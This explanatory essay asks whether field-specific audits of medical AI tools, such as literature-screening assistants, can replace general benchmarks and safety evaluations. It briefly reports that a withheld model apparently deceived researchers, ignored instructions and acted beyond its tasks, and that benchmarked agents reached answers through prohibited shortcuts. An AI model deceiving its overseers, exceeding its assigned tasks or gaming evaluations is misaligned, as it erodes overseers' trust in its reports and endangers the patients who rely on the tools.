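# Can domain-specific audits of AI tools substitute for general model evaluations in medicine?

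## Models, tools and skills, and how each is tested

Some medical AI products run on a general-purpose language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Their developers add instructions, a search function, data sources, program code and a user interface. The model's published test scores cover only the model, but doctors and researchers use the whole product. One response is to audit the product against the standards of the field that will use it. How far such audits can replace tests of the underlying model matters to hospitals, research bodies and the people who decide whether a model goes on sale.

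The EU's AI Act distinguishes models from systems. Under *Recital 97*, a model becomes an "AI system" only when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. A company that sells a system built on its own model must meet the obligations for both.

### The layers of a screening assistant

A systematic review answers one health question by combining the sound studies that have tested it, and most clinical guidelines are based on such reviews. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) describes the steps: a team writes a protocol, searches the databases, screens every record against fixed inclusion criteria, extracts data from the studies that qualify, judges their quality and pools the results. Screening takes much of the time, and people may sort tens of thousands of records by hand to find a handful of studies. A literature-screening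 assistant does some of this sorting. It takes a title and abstract and returns "include" or "exclude".

Two numbers describe how well it does this. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of relevant records it keeps, and specificity is the share of irrelevant records it throws out. Reviewers usually care more about sensitivity, because a study lost at this stage may never reach the review, whereas a wrongly kept record takes somebody a few minutes to deal with later.

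At the bottom of the assistant sits the **model**, the trained network before anyone builds anything around it. A weak model misreads abstracts. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, researchers ran three models on the same five reviews. At the title-and-abstract stage Llama 3.1 kept between 90% and 100% of the eligible studies, and Qwen 2.5 only 77% to 89%. (The team refined its prompts as it went, so the gap may not be entirely the models' doing, and both models are old by now.)

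A **skill** is a reusable package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an AI agent loads to do one kind of task. An agent here is a model running in software that lets it open files, run code and take several steps in a row. *Scientific Agent Skills* (Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of 163 skills for research work, each a folder with an instruction file. The agent sees only a short description of each skill until a task seems to need one, then reads the full file. A skill for a screening assistant might explain how to apply the inclusion criteria, what to do when an abstract is ambiguous, and whether a trial protocol without results counts.

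Errors at this layer tend to be procedural. Kassis and colleagues give the example of an agent that counts a hundred cells from each of three mice as three hundred independent replicates. The code runs, but the analysis is invalid. They wrote most of the skills themselves and report no task-level evaluation of the library, so their work does not prove that the written rules prevent such errors.

*Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* (Adam, Abosabie and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a prompt's wording affects screening. It ran 515 different prompts on each of three older open models, using four published reviews as the reference. Average sensitivity per prompt ranged from 35.6% to 98.8%. The high figures are weaker evidence of good screening than they seem, because a prompt can reach high sensitivity by accepting nearly every paper,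 and the least selective prompt had a specificity of only 4.6%. A skill is more than a prompt, but it consists mostly of this kind of text, and bad text can evidently make a usable model perform badly.

The **tool** is the product: one or more models with their own prompts, data sources, code and interface, built for a particular use. It includes what Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, call the agent harness, the software that connects the model to files and scripts and loads the skills. Building a tool involves many small engineering choices, such as how many abstracts to send to the model at once. Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026), in *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, tested this choice on a Cochrane review of stem-cell treatment after heart attack, using 790 records, of which 93 were relevant. With GPT-5 mini and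 an unchanged prompt, sensitivity fell from 0.88 at 200 abstracts per request to 0.48 at 400, so the number of relevant records missed rose from about 11 to about 48. The larger GPT-5 returned no usable answer at 400, a failure that a user would notice more easily than missing records.

Skills and tools are hard to tell apart in practice. According to the RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis) guidance, which Cochrane quotes in its account of choosing AI tools, "writing prompts for a language model is building an AI tool." On that view, a researcher who writes their own screening prompt for a chatbot has built an unaudited tool.

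Results also depend on the human workflow, including who checks the output, when, and how closely. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) compares several workflows using one model, gpt-oss-120b. When the model screened the abstracts and then the full texts of the papers it had kept, recall was 0.81. When humans screened the abstracts and the model screened only the full texts, recall was 0.92. Some of that gain probably arose because recall was measured against the human reviewers' own decisions. Giving the model every full text, with no abstract screening, brought recall to 0.89 without human help, but took 2.3 times as long and raised the cost of converting the papers to text from $37 to $303.

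Having a person check an AI tool's output does not always help, because people defer to software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The AI was simulated and its errors were frequent (12 of the last 40 cases), so these are not rates to expect in a clinic.

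### Benchmarks, safety evaluations and audits

A **general evaluation** tests the model itself, independent of any particular product. The two kinds are capability benchmarks and safety evaluations. A **domain-specific audit** is a structured check of one tool or skill against the standards of the field where people will use it.

| Test | Who usually runs it | Object | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
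| Capability benchmark | Model developers, academic groups | The model, on a fixed set of items | Which model to build on |
| Safety evaluation | Model developers, outside testers | The model's behaviour | Whether to release the model, and with what safeguards |
| Domain-specific audit | Professional bodies, researchers, buyers, tool developers | One tool or one skill | Whether to release or adopt it for a given task |

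MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, is a typical capability benchmark. People often use benchmark scores to choose models. Fagerberg and colleagues, for example, picked Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 because both ranked near the top of common leaderboards, then added a cheaper model from each family. Leaderboard rank is a sensible basis for a shortlist, but it did not predict that one of the cheaper models would lose half the relevant records at a large batch size. Construct validity is the extent to which a benchmark measures the quality people take it to measure. Agents complicate this further because a model needs a harness around it to use files or run code. Li and colleagues object that existing agent benchmarks combine the effects of model, harness and added instructions into a single pass rate.

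Safety evaluations look at how a model tends to behave, for example whether it deceives, goes beyond its instructions or can help someone do harm. They inform the decision whether to release a model, which comes before anyone builds a medical tool on it. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, so builders of screening assistants never had to judge it. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the company withheld the model because it fell short on safety. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays press reports that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks.

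The European Union's AI Act makes some of this testing compulsory. *Article 55* requires providers to evaluate general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities could cause large-scale damage. Under *Recital 114*, providers should do this particularly before a model first goes on the market, and the evaluation should include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

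Audits vary much more in form, and some are checks of documents. Flemyng's *Right tool, right job* sets out what Cochrane, the international network best known for systematic reviews, wants reviewers to check before they use an AI tool: its purpose, the origin of its training and test data, and its validation, usability, licence and documentation. Reasons for rejecting a tool include having no published validation in a relevant context, and performance claims that rest only on the developer's own studies. The current advice for every tool that runs on a large language model is to "proceed with mitigations", which means that either a person verifies the output or the team validates the tool within its own review.

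Cochrane applied this to 48 proposals from developers, of which 18 passed an initial screen for coverage, maturity and price. An advisory group considered the nine with the highest scores, dropped two because they lacked public evaluation studies, and ranked the other seven. Cochrane announced Laser AI and Nested Knowledge as the top two. It acknowledges that this process relied on information from the developers, not on real-world use of the tools. It also followed a RAISE rule that matters for any audit: when a platform contains several AI systems, such as one for screening and one for data extraction, each needs a separate assessment.

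Other audits run the tool. The two tools Cochrane chose went into CESAR, a study that compares AI tools with human-only work across roughly 15 review updates and can drop or add tools as results come in. Its protocol, *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)*, describes validating "entire workflows rather than individual technologies". The study set its rules for dropping tools in advance. For screening, it drops a tool if the measured sensitivity is below 80% or the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is below 95%. An assistant that sent GPT-5 mini 400 abstracts at a time would fail both tests. Flemyng says the field has no agreed standard for "good enough", so these cut-offs are one group's considered choice.

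Audits can also involve financial interests. Gartlehner, one of CESAR's designers, discloses in *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* that the research institute RTI International, one of Gartlehner's two affiliations, made an equity investment in Nested Knowledge in 2024. Gartlehner reports no personal ties to either tool.

Skills can go through the same kind of check before release. *MedSkillAudit* (Hou, Lao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a largely automated audit for medical research skills.

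### Measuring agreement between raters

If software does the auditing, someone has to measure how well its verdicts agree with those of experts. Two standard measures are the **intraclass correlation (ICC)**, for numerical scores, and **Cohen's kappa**, for categories such as "reject" or "release". Both equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and both can be negative.

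Suppose two raters score five skills out of 100. Below 60 means reject, 60 to 79 means revise, and 80 or more means release.

| Skill | Rater A | Rater B | A's verdict | B's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 70 | Reject | Revise |
| 2 | 55 | 75 | Reject | Revise |
| 3 | 60 | 80 | Revise | Release |
| 4 | 65 | 85 | Revise | Release |
| 5 | 70 | 90 | Revise | Release |

The raters put the skills in exactly the same order, and an ordinary correlation between their scores would be a perfect 1. But B is always 20 points more generous. The version of the ICC that Hou and colleagues use, ICC(2,1), measures absolute agreement, so it penalises that gap. Roughly, it is the share of all the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the skills:

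ICC = variance between skills ÷ (variance between skills + variance between raters + leftover error)

The skills' average scores (60, 65, 70, 75, 80) have a variance of 62.5. The raters' averages (60 and 80) have a variance of 200, and there is no leftover error. So the ICC is 62.5 ÷ 262.5, or 0.24. If B were only 5 points more generous, it would be 0.83. It would also be 0.83 if the raters stayed 20 points apart but the skills' averages were spaced 20 points apart instead of 5. The same raters, scoring the same way, therefore get a low ICC on a batch of similar items and a high one on a varied batch.

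Kappa measures agreement between raters, corrected for the matches expected by chance given how often each rater uses each category. Unweighted kappa gives no credit for verdicts that are close but not identical. Linearly weighted kappa gives partial credit based on distance. On this three-step scale, verdicts one step apart get half credit and verdicts two steps apart get none. A and B are one step apart every time, so their average credit is 0.5. Pairing their verdicts at random would also give an average of 0.5, so their weighted kappa is 0 even though they agree completely about which skills are better.

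That result is a problem for deciding which skills to release, since rater A would release none and rater B would release three, but either rater will do for picking the best of the five.

### Three questions in place of one

Audits and general evaluations inform different decisions, so whether an audit can substitute for a general evaluation depends on the decision.

When a review team or hospital department judges whether a tool suits a task, it has to decide whether an audit can replace benchmark scores. The evidence on this is fairly direct and covers whether exam scores track performance on clinical work, and how much results change when the model stays the same but the skill, software or user changes.

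Whether an audit can replace a safety evaluation of the model depends on which faults each test would catch. An audit of a screening assistant counts the studies the assistant missed. That count might never reveal a tendency to deceive or to act outside the assigned task, and a tool can pass every check of its output even though its model would behave badly in another setting.

Cochrane had room to test only two of its 48 candidates, and human reviewers will not read every published skill. An LLM judge, a language model that grades the output of AI systems in place of a human rater, could cover far more. The test of whether it can stand in for expert review is its agreement with experts, measured by ICC or kappa. That figure means little without a measure of how well the experts agree with each other.

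## Why a model's score need not carry over to a tool

Suppose a review team is considering a screening assistant whose underlying model scores 95% on MedQA. To conclude from that score that its reviewers will miss few studies when they use the product, the team has to make four inferences, each with its own assumptions: that the score on the test items reflects an ability, that the ability carries over to the tasks in a workflow, that performance on those tasks carries over to the finished tool, and that the tool's performance carries over to what happens when people use it.

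Specialists in educational testing have worked on this problem for decades. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) lists the four inferences in Michael Kane's original framework for validating tests: scoring, generalization, extrapolation and implication. Roughly, an examiner turns answers into a score, assumes the score holds for similar questions and for life outside the exam, and then acts on it. An AI tool needs an extra inference, from the model to the product, because the model is only one part of the product, whereas a candidate who passes a medical exam becomes the doctor.

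In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) apply the same framework to machine learning. They argue that a score alone supports only an inference about how the model would do on more items of the same kind. Even that inference normally requires that the test items played no part in building the model, that they are independent draws from one population, and that there are enough of them. Stronger inferences need further assumptions, which someone has to state and check.

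### From test items to an ability

A construct is a quality that nobody can measure directly, such as depression, intelligence or medical knowledge. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes two classic signs of construct validity. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate (convergent validity), and they should correlate more strongly than scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). If models' scores on mathematics tests correlate as strongly with their geography scores as with each other, there is little reason to think the tests measure a distinct mathematical ability rather than a general skill at benchmarks.

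Much of the criticism of AI benchmarks on these grounds goes back to Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. They examined ImageNet, a large image-classification dataset, and GLUE, a set of language tasks. Researchers treated high scores on these as progress towards general visual or language understanding. Raji and colleagues argued that no finite dataset can represent such a vague ability, and that the makers of such benchmarks had mostly assembled whatever tasks were easily available. They objected to the claims people based on benchmarks, but did not deny that benchmarks are useful.

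In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The paper also shows how reusing a human exam as a benchmark can mislead. Candidates sit the AIME mathematics competition without calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to handle on paper, and a model's score on it would not predict performance on large numbers.

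Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, found that 60% of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models over five years tested models on public benchmarks made from medical exams. Examiners have refined licensing exams over decades by observing how people perform. They can reasonably assume that a person who has the knowledge can also reason with it, but no one has justified the same assumption for models.

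In *Context Matching is not Reasoning*, Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025) took exam questions that models had answered correctly, removed the right option, and added an instruction that the answer might be "none of the above". Most of the eight models recognised that no option was right in less than 40% of cases. The models were of the GPT-o1 generation, so newer ones may well do better. But the experiment shows how a model can answer correctly by picking the most plausible option, which is not much use to a doctor who has no list of options to choose from. Wen and colleagues still recommend multiple-choice tests for a quick first impression of a model.

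Scoring can also fail in more basic ways. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of ten agent benchmarks in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks.

### From an ability to a workflow

A model might have the medical knowledge that MedQA is supposed to measure and still do badly at clinical work. One reason is that benchmarks cover only part of that work. Alaa and colleagues found that MedQA favours diagnosis over treatment, and that its tidy case descriptions contain far fewer medical concepts than real clinical notes. The models they tested were also less accurate on matched hospital cases than on the exam questions. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used complete real-world tasks.

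The work may also require a different ability. *FDARxBench* (2026) tests whether models can combine information from several passages of US drug-approval documents. Across ten models, scores on this task had a correlation of −0.41 with MedQA scores. Ten models are too few to show that the relationship is negative, since a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.83 to 0.30, but a strong positive relationship is unlikely, at least among those models.

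Then there is the number of steps. As *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) points out, knowledge benchmarks often look at a single moment, whereas clinical work proceeds in stages. Consider what has to go right for one relevant trial in a systematic review. The search must find it, the abstract screen must keep it, the full-text screen must keep it again, somebody or something must extract its results correctly, and the quality rating must be right. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all five succeed with probability

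0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.77

So the workflow mishandles nearly a quarter of the relevant trials, although no single step has an alarming error rate. For the whole workflow to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99% of the time.

The 77% figure assumes that the steps fail independently, which is often false. If the same awkwardly written trials cause every step to fail, overall success could be as high as 95%. If no two steps fail on the same trial, it falls to 75%, so 77% is close to the worst case for steps of this quality. A later step that catches earlier mistakes would improve overall success, but a score for any one step doesn't show whether the tool has such a check.

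Caban applies similar arithmetic to evaluation itself. If a test loses 30% of its validity because the tasks are unrepresentative, 20% because simulated users behave differently from real ones and 25% because the grader is unreliable, at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.42 of its validity remains. Caban calls this a heuristic, not a theorem. It deserves less trust than the five-step calculation, because validity is not a probability and nobody knows whether the losses multiply. It is still a fair warning to auditors, who may also use invented tasks, simulated users and automated graders.

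### From a workflow to a tool and its users

Every product that runs on a model shares that model's MedQA score, so the score cannot help anyone choose between two products that use the same model but differ in instructions, data sources or code. The differences in performance can be large, as GPT-5 mini's losses at the bigger batch size showed.

A tool's overall average score can also mislead. For example, two tools that answer medication questions might be tested on 1,000 cases, 50 of which involve a dangerous drug interaction.

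| | Routine cases right (of 950) | High-risk cases right (of 50) | All cases right (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Tool B | 885 | 15 | 900 |

Tool A and Tool B both average 90%, but Tool A gets 5 of the dangerous cases wrong and Tool B gets 35 wrong. Tool B is slightly better at routine questions, and there are so many of those that the difference doesn't show in the average. An audit that reports only an average has the same defect, so a sensible auditor decides in advance which cases matter most and reports the results on them separately.

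Finally, how much harm a tool's errors do depends on whether its users notice them. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions on mammograms mostly did not. Finding out whether users will notice a tool's errors requires testing the tool and its users together.

### When an audit replaces a general evaluation

These are all reasons to prefer testing the tool. Whether testing the tool makes the model's own results unnecessary is a separate question. **An audit replaces a general evaluation for a given decision if, once the decision-maker knows what the audit found, no general result consistent with those findings would change the decision.**

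Whether an audit meets that definition can depend on its result. The rules of Cochrane's CESAR study would exclude a screening tool with a measured sensitivity of 60%, whatever its model's leaderboard position. A pass is less conclusive, because someone who has seen a tool succeed on a few dozen records could reasonably change their decision on learning that its model is among the weakest available.

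An audit can replace a benchmark without agreeing with it. Even if the two ranked products in opposite orders, the audit would be a full replacement if it measured what the buyer cares about precisely enough. An audit that agrees closely with a benchmark may still miss a fault that would have changed the buyer's mind.

### The case for the general score

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a published general score is still useful evidence about tasks that nobody has tested. It also costs little to use, whereas an audit is slow and expensive and covers few cases.

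It is well established that models which score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model configurations scored on the same twelve benchmarks in a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. A single weighted sum of the scores, the first principal component, captured 79.4% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models, though its data came from the same leaderboard operator. Epoch AI, a research group, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 in its own collection of benchmarks, and 0.68 even between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

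Zhu also tried the prediction that a buyer would want to make. The leaderboard includes four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or multi-step tool use. Zhu hid one at a time and predicted each model's score on it from the model's average on the other eleven. That simple average accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores. (The other eleven included the remaining work benchmarks, and Zhu notes that hiding all four at once would have been a harder test.)

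Some evidence from medicine also suggests that a model's exam score need not carry over to other uses. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, ranked 71 models by their accuracy on exam questions and compared that ranking with other evaluations. On their measure, 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and negative values mean the order tends to reverse. Agreement with users' preferences on medical questions was 0.57 across 36 models. For summaries of clinical notes it was −0.30 across 14 models, which could easily be chance.

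The general factor is real, but how much it helps somebody choose a tool is less clear, partly because it partly reflects when models were released. Newer models beat older ones at nearly everything, and Zhu's main factor follows release date closely. A buyer usually chooses among models released within a few months of one another, where that trend gives little help. The factor may also be weaker within such a narrow window. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that it explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024 but only 64% among those released after September 2024. The later group had only four models, so this is weak evidence at most.

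Prediction errors also matter more on a shortlist. Across all the models, Zhu's average typically missed the hidden scores by 0.47 standard deviations. That is accurate enough to separate a strong model from a poor one, but an error of that size could reverse the order of shortlisted models, which are all near the top and close together. Some medical benchmarks no longer separate top models. In Zhao, Yang and colleagues' *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), ten systems each answered between 311 and 318 of 319 guideline questions correctly.

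It also matters why the scores move together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability drives performance everywhere, so a model that improves at coding also improves at jobs nobody thought to test. In the "contingent" one, models have many separate abilities, and developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. If the contingent explanation is right, a general score is a poor guide to a niche task that no developer worked on, and many medical research tasks are niche. Epoch AI sees slight evidence for this explanation in a second, smaller pattern in its data, in which Anthropic's Claude models did well on agent tasks and relatively badly on vision and mathematics.

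The most serious limitation of such data is that the operator of Zhu's leaderboard runs every model in the same surrounding software. This is the right way to compare models, but it removes the variation that an audit is meant to detect. A correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks, or even 0.99, would not show whether a particular company built its screening assistant well.

### What a clean audit can show

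The complaint that audits cover few cases has a precise form. Suppose a tool fails on a fraction *p* of cases, and an auditor tries *n* independent cases drawn at random from those the tool will meet. The chance that it passes all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set that chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

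Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is close to 3/*n*. This is the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate after *n* cases without a failure.

| Cases, all passed | Exact upper bound | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

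A tool that handles 30 cases perfectly may therefore still fail on nearly one in ten. The uncertainty is greater for rare, dangerous cases. If 5% of cases are high-risk, a random sample of 100 contains about five of them, and five clean results leave an upper bound of 45% on their failure rate. An auditor would need around 60,000 randomly sampled cases to bring that bound down to 0.1%. Selecting high-risk cases on purpose cuts the number to 3,000, which is still a great deal of work for physicians.

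The bound also depends on sampling conditions like those that Freiesleben and Zezulka set out for benchmarks. Thirty variations on one patient do not count as thirty independent cases, and a perfect record proves very little if the developer tuned the tool on the test cases.

General scores can fill part of this gap, because the bound leaves out everything the buyer knew before the audit. Suppose good tools fail on 1% of cases and bad ones on 10%, and a tool is 75% likely to be good if its model has a strong benchmark score but only 25% likely if the score is weak. (These numbers are invented, and a real score may shift the odds much less.) The buyer will accept at most a 5% chance of getting a bad tool. After 30 cases without a failure, that chance is about 2% with a strong score and 15% with a weak one, so the buyer would accept the tool only if the score was strong. After 100 such cases,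 the chance is below 0.1% either way, so the buyer no longer needs the benchmark score to decide.

A buyer choosing a product can use a benchmark to draw up a shortlist and to add some confidence to a small audit. The benchmark becomes less useful as the audit grows, provided that the audit cases resemble the buyer's own. It cannot replace an audit, because it does not test anything the developer added to the model.

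An audit of ordinary size would probably miss a dangerous fault that appears once in several thousand cases, and the fault would not visibly change a model's average score on a general benchmark. To find such a fault, testers have to suspect it and build cases that provoke it.

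## Exam scores compared with scores on clinical tasks

Critics of medical exam scores usually point out that models do much better on exams than on tests that resemble clinical work. Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 39 medical benchmarks in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*. Of these, 21 tested knowledge, 15 tested practice and three tested both. Leading models scored 84% to 90% on questions in the style of US licensing exams. Scores were lower on the practice tests, at about 46% on DiagnosisArena, which tests diagnosis; 70% on MedAgentBench, where a model works through cases in a simulated record system; and 60% on HealthBench, which grades health conversations against physicians' criteria.

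Those figures are from 2025, and newer models would probably score higher, but the gap has not closed. The best results on two clinical tests from 2026, described below, were 39% and 76%.

### What a lower score can show

Gong and colleagues conclude that exam scores are "insufficient and misleading proxies for clinical readiness". The gap between exam and clinical scores supports part of this conclusion, because a model that scores 90% on an exam should not be expected to score 90% on clinical tasks. But models can be expected to score lower on a harder test, so a lower clinical score does not by itself show that the exam fails to predict clinical results. Suppose three models take an exam and two clinical tests.

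| | Exam | Clinical test 1 | Clinical test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 45% |
| Model B | 87% | 54% | 60% |
| Model C | 84% | 48% | 57% |

The average score on each clinical test is 54%, 33 points below the exam average. Exam scores still predict scores on the first clinical test perfectly. A model that scores one point lower on the exam scores two points lower on that test, so a buyer who knew only the exam scores would pick the right model. On the second test, the model with the best exam score comes last. Researchers can tell these situations apart only by running the same models on the exam and the clinical test, then checking whether the ranking changes and how much of the variation in clinical scores the exam scores don't explain.

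The review can't show whether models rank the same way on exams and clinical tasks, because its score ranges come from separate studies, which may not have tested the same models. It does cite one closer comparison, in which average diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% on written case descriptions to 62.7% in multi-turn conversations with patients. But the average could have fallen without changing the models' ranking.

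Gaps of this size also occur between exams. In *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, models averaged 78% on MedQA but only 24% on MedXpertQA, another set of multiple-choice questions. The two still rank models similarly. When Luo and colleagues ordered 71 models by their accuracy on a mix of exam questions, that order had an agreement of 0.89 with the MedQA ranking and 0.76 with the MedXpertQA ranking, where 1 means the same order. (The mix included questions from both sets, which pushes the figures up.)

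### Tests that use clinical text and records

Tests on clinical material are still useful because they show where models go wrong. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks from 59 collections of real clinical text in nine languages. Most of the tasks use health records or case reports, and the rest use online consultations. Without worked examples in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest overall score, 44.8 out of 100. This score averages different metrics over tasks as different as billing coding and summarization, so it is not the percentage of correct answers.

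Wu and colleagues then put five worked examples in each prompt. Scores rose for 91 of the 95 models, and the older Gemini 1.5 Pro moved into first place with 55.5. The top model on the same clinical tasks therefore depended on the prompt, which a tool's developer writes.

*A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs illuminating safety and effectiveness* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CSEDB, a set of 2,069 open questions developed by 32 specialists and covering 26 clinical departments. The benchmark has 17 safety criteria and 13 effectiveness criteria, with the heaviest weights on potentially fatal errors. Six models from the first half of 2025 averaged 57.2%, and performance dropped by 13.3% in high-risk scenarios, a difference that a single exam score would not show.

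CSEDB's ranking of the models deserves less weight. MedGPT, a medical model, came first by a wide margin, whereas in BRIDGE most medical models did no better than their general-purpose counterparts. MedGPT's maker, Medlinker, is the first affiliation listed on the CSEDB paper, and DeepSeek-R1 graded the answers even though it was one of the six models tested. These conflicts of interest probably affect the high-risk drop less, because it is an average over all six models.

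*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 38 models cope with new cases, using 2,756 that physicians had answered in online medical communities since 2023. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 39.2%. The score is low partly because of the grading method. A small language model turned the physicians' replies into criteria, and an answer lost marks for leaving out what the physician had mentioned.

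84% of the models did worse on cases from after their training data ended. Some of the older cases may have been in that data, or medical knowledge may have changed since. Giving the models retrieved medical information recovered much of the loss, which suggests that outdated knowledge caused a large part of it. A tool with a good search function could fix outdated knowledge without a new model.

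*CliniCARE-Bench*, from the data and evaluation company Scale AI, also examines how an agent reached its answer. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems, each consisting of a model and its harness, on 750 cases. They wrote 25 questions and paired each with the real, de-identified hospital records of 30 patients. One question is whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent has to find the right blood tests, establish a baseline, apply published criteria and answer yes or no, or report that the evidence is missing or ambiguous. Accuracy ranged from 65.3% to 76.1%.

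Chatrath and colleagues also logged every step and recalculated accuracy without counting correct answers that agents had reached through prohibited shortcuts. Scores fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points, and the ranking changed. In a shorter article on the benchmark, Chatrath, Zhu and Xue (2026) report that Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 72.7% to 57.9%, which put it behind all but one of the Claude and Codex systems.

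The article describes a patient with cirrhosis who arrived confused and had fluid in the abdomen. In such a patient, the most dangerous possible cause of the confusion is an infection of the fluid, and the only way to check is to take a sample. Nobody had taken one, so the right answer was "lack of data". Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a definite answer anyway, and seven ruled out infection based on other tests. An exam question would normally have included the missing result.

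The reference answers could favour tested systems from the same model families as the judges. Three systems, running Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each judged every case, and clinicians settled only the 11 cases on which all three disagreed. Clinicians who independently judged a sample of cases agreed with the reference answers 91% of the time, so the answers are probably good enough for the broad findings but less reliable for small differences between systems.

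The benchmark also gives some indication of whether a fault comes from the model or the harness. Chatrath, Zhu and Xue report that the correctness of an answer depended mainly on the model, while the precision of its citations depended on the harness and hardly differed between small and frontier models. A hospital that needs to trace each conclusion back to the patient's record would therefore learn little from a model's score about how precise the citations will be.

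### Whether the rankings agree

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025), a checklist for medical benchmarks, includes an item on whether developers have evidence that their benchmark's scores correlate with performance in clinical use. Even a small clinical validation earns full marks. Correlations between exam scores and scores on other tests are easier to get, and Luo and colleagues provide the most useful set.

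Their measure, Kendall's tau, compares models in pairs. It is the number of pairs that two tests put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. In the invented example above, the exam and the second clinical test put one pair in the same order and two in opposite orders, so tau is (1 − 2) ÷ 3, or −0.33. If there are no ties, adding 1 to tau and halving the result gives the share of pairs in the same order.

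| Test compared with exam accuracy | Models | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedHELM, a suite of varied medical tasks | 6 | 0.73 | 87% |
| HealthBench conversations | 8 | 0.55 | 77% |
| Medical safety questions | 14 | 0.51 | 75% |
| Open-ended clinical questions | 12 | 0.46 | 73% |
| Experts' preferences between answers | 21 | 0.44 | 72% |
| Writing clinical notes | 14 | 0.34 | 67% |
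| Summarising clinical notes | 14 | −0.30 | 35% |

On most of these tests, exam accuracy puts two models in the right order roughly three times in four, compared with half the time by guessing. Exam scores therefore predict performance on other medical tasks to some extent. Agreement is weakest on the two note-handling tasks, which are closest to routine paperwork. Neither of those results is firm, however, because with only 14 models, chance alone would produce correlations between about −0.39 and 0.39 in 19 cases out of 20.

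Crude scoring of the exam does not seem to explain the disagreement. Luo and colleagues also tried item response theory, a method from educational testing that accounts for how hard each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. It raised tau by no more than about 0.04 on any of these tests.

The figure of three pairs in four probably also overstates how useful the exam is to buyers. The 71 models in the full ranking ranged from 3 billion to over 400 billion parameters, so many pairs were easier to order than those on a hospital's shortlist.

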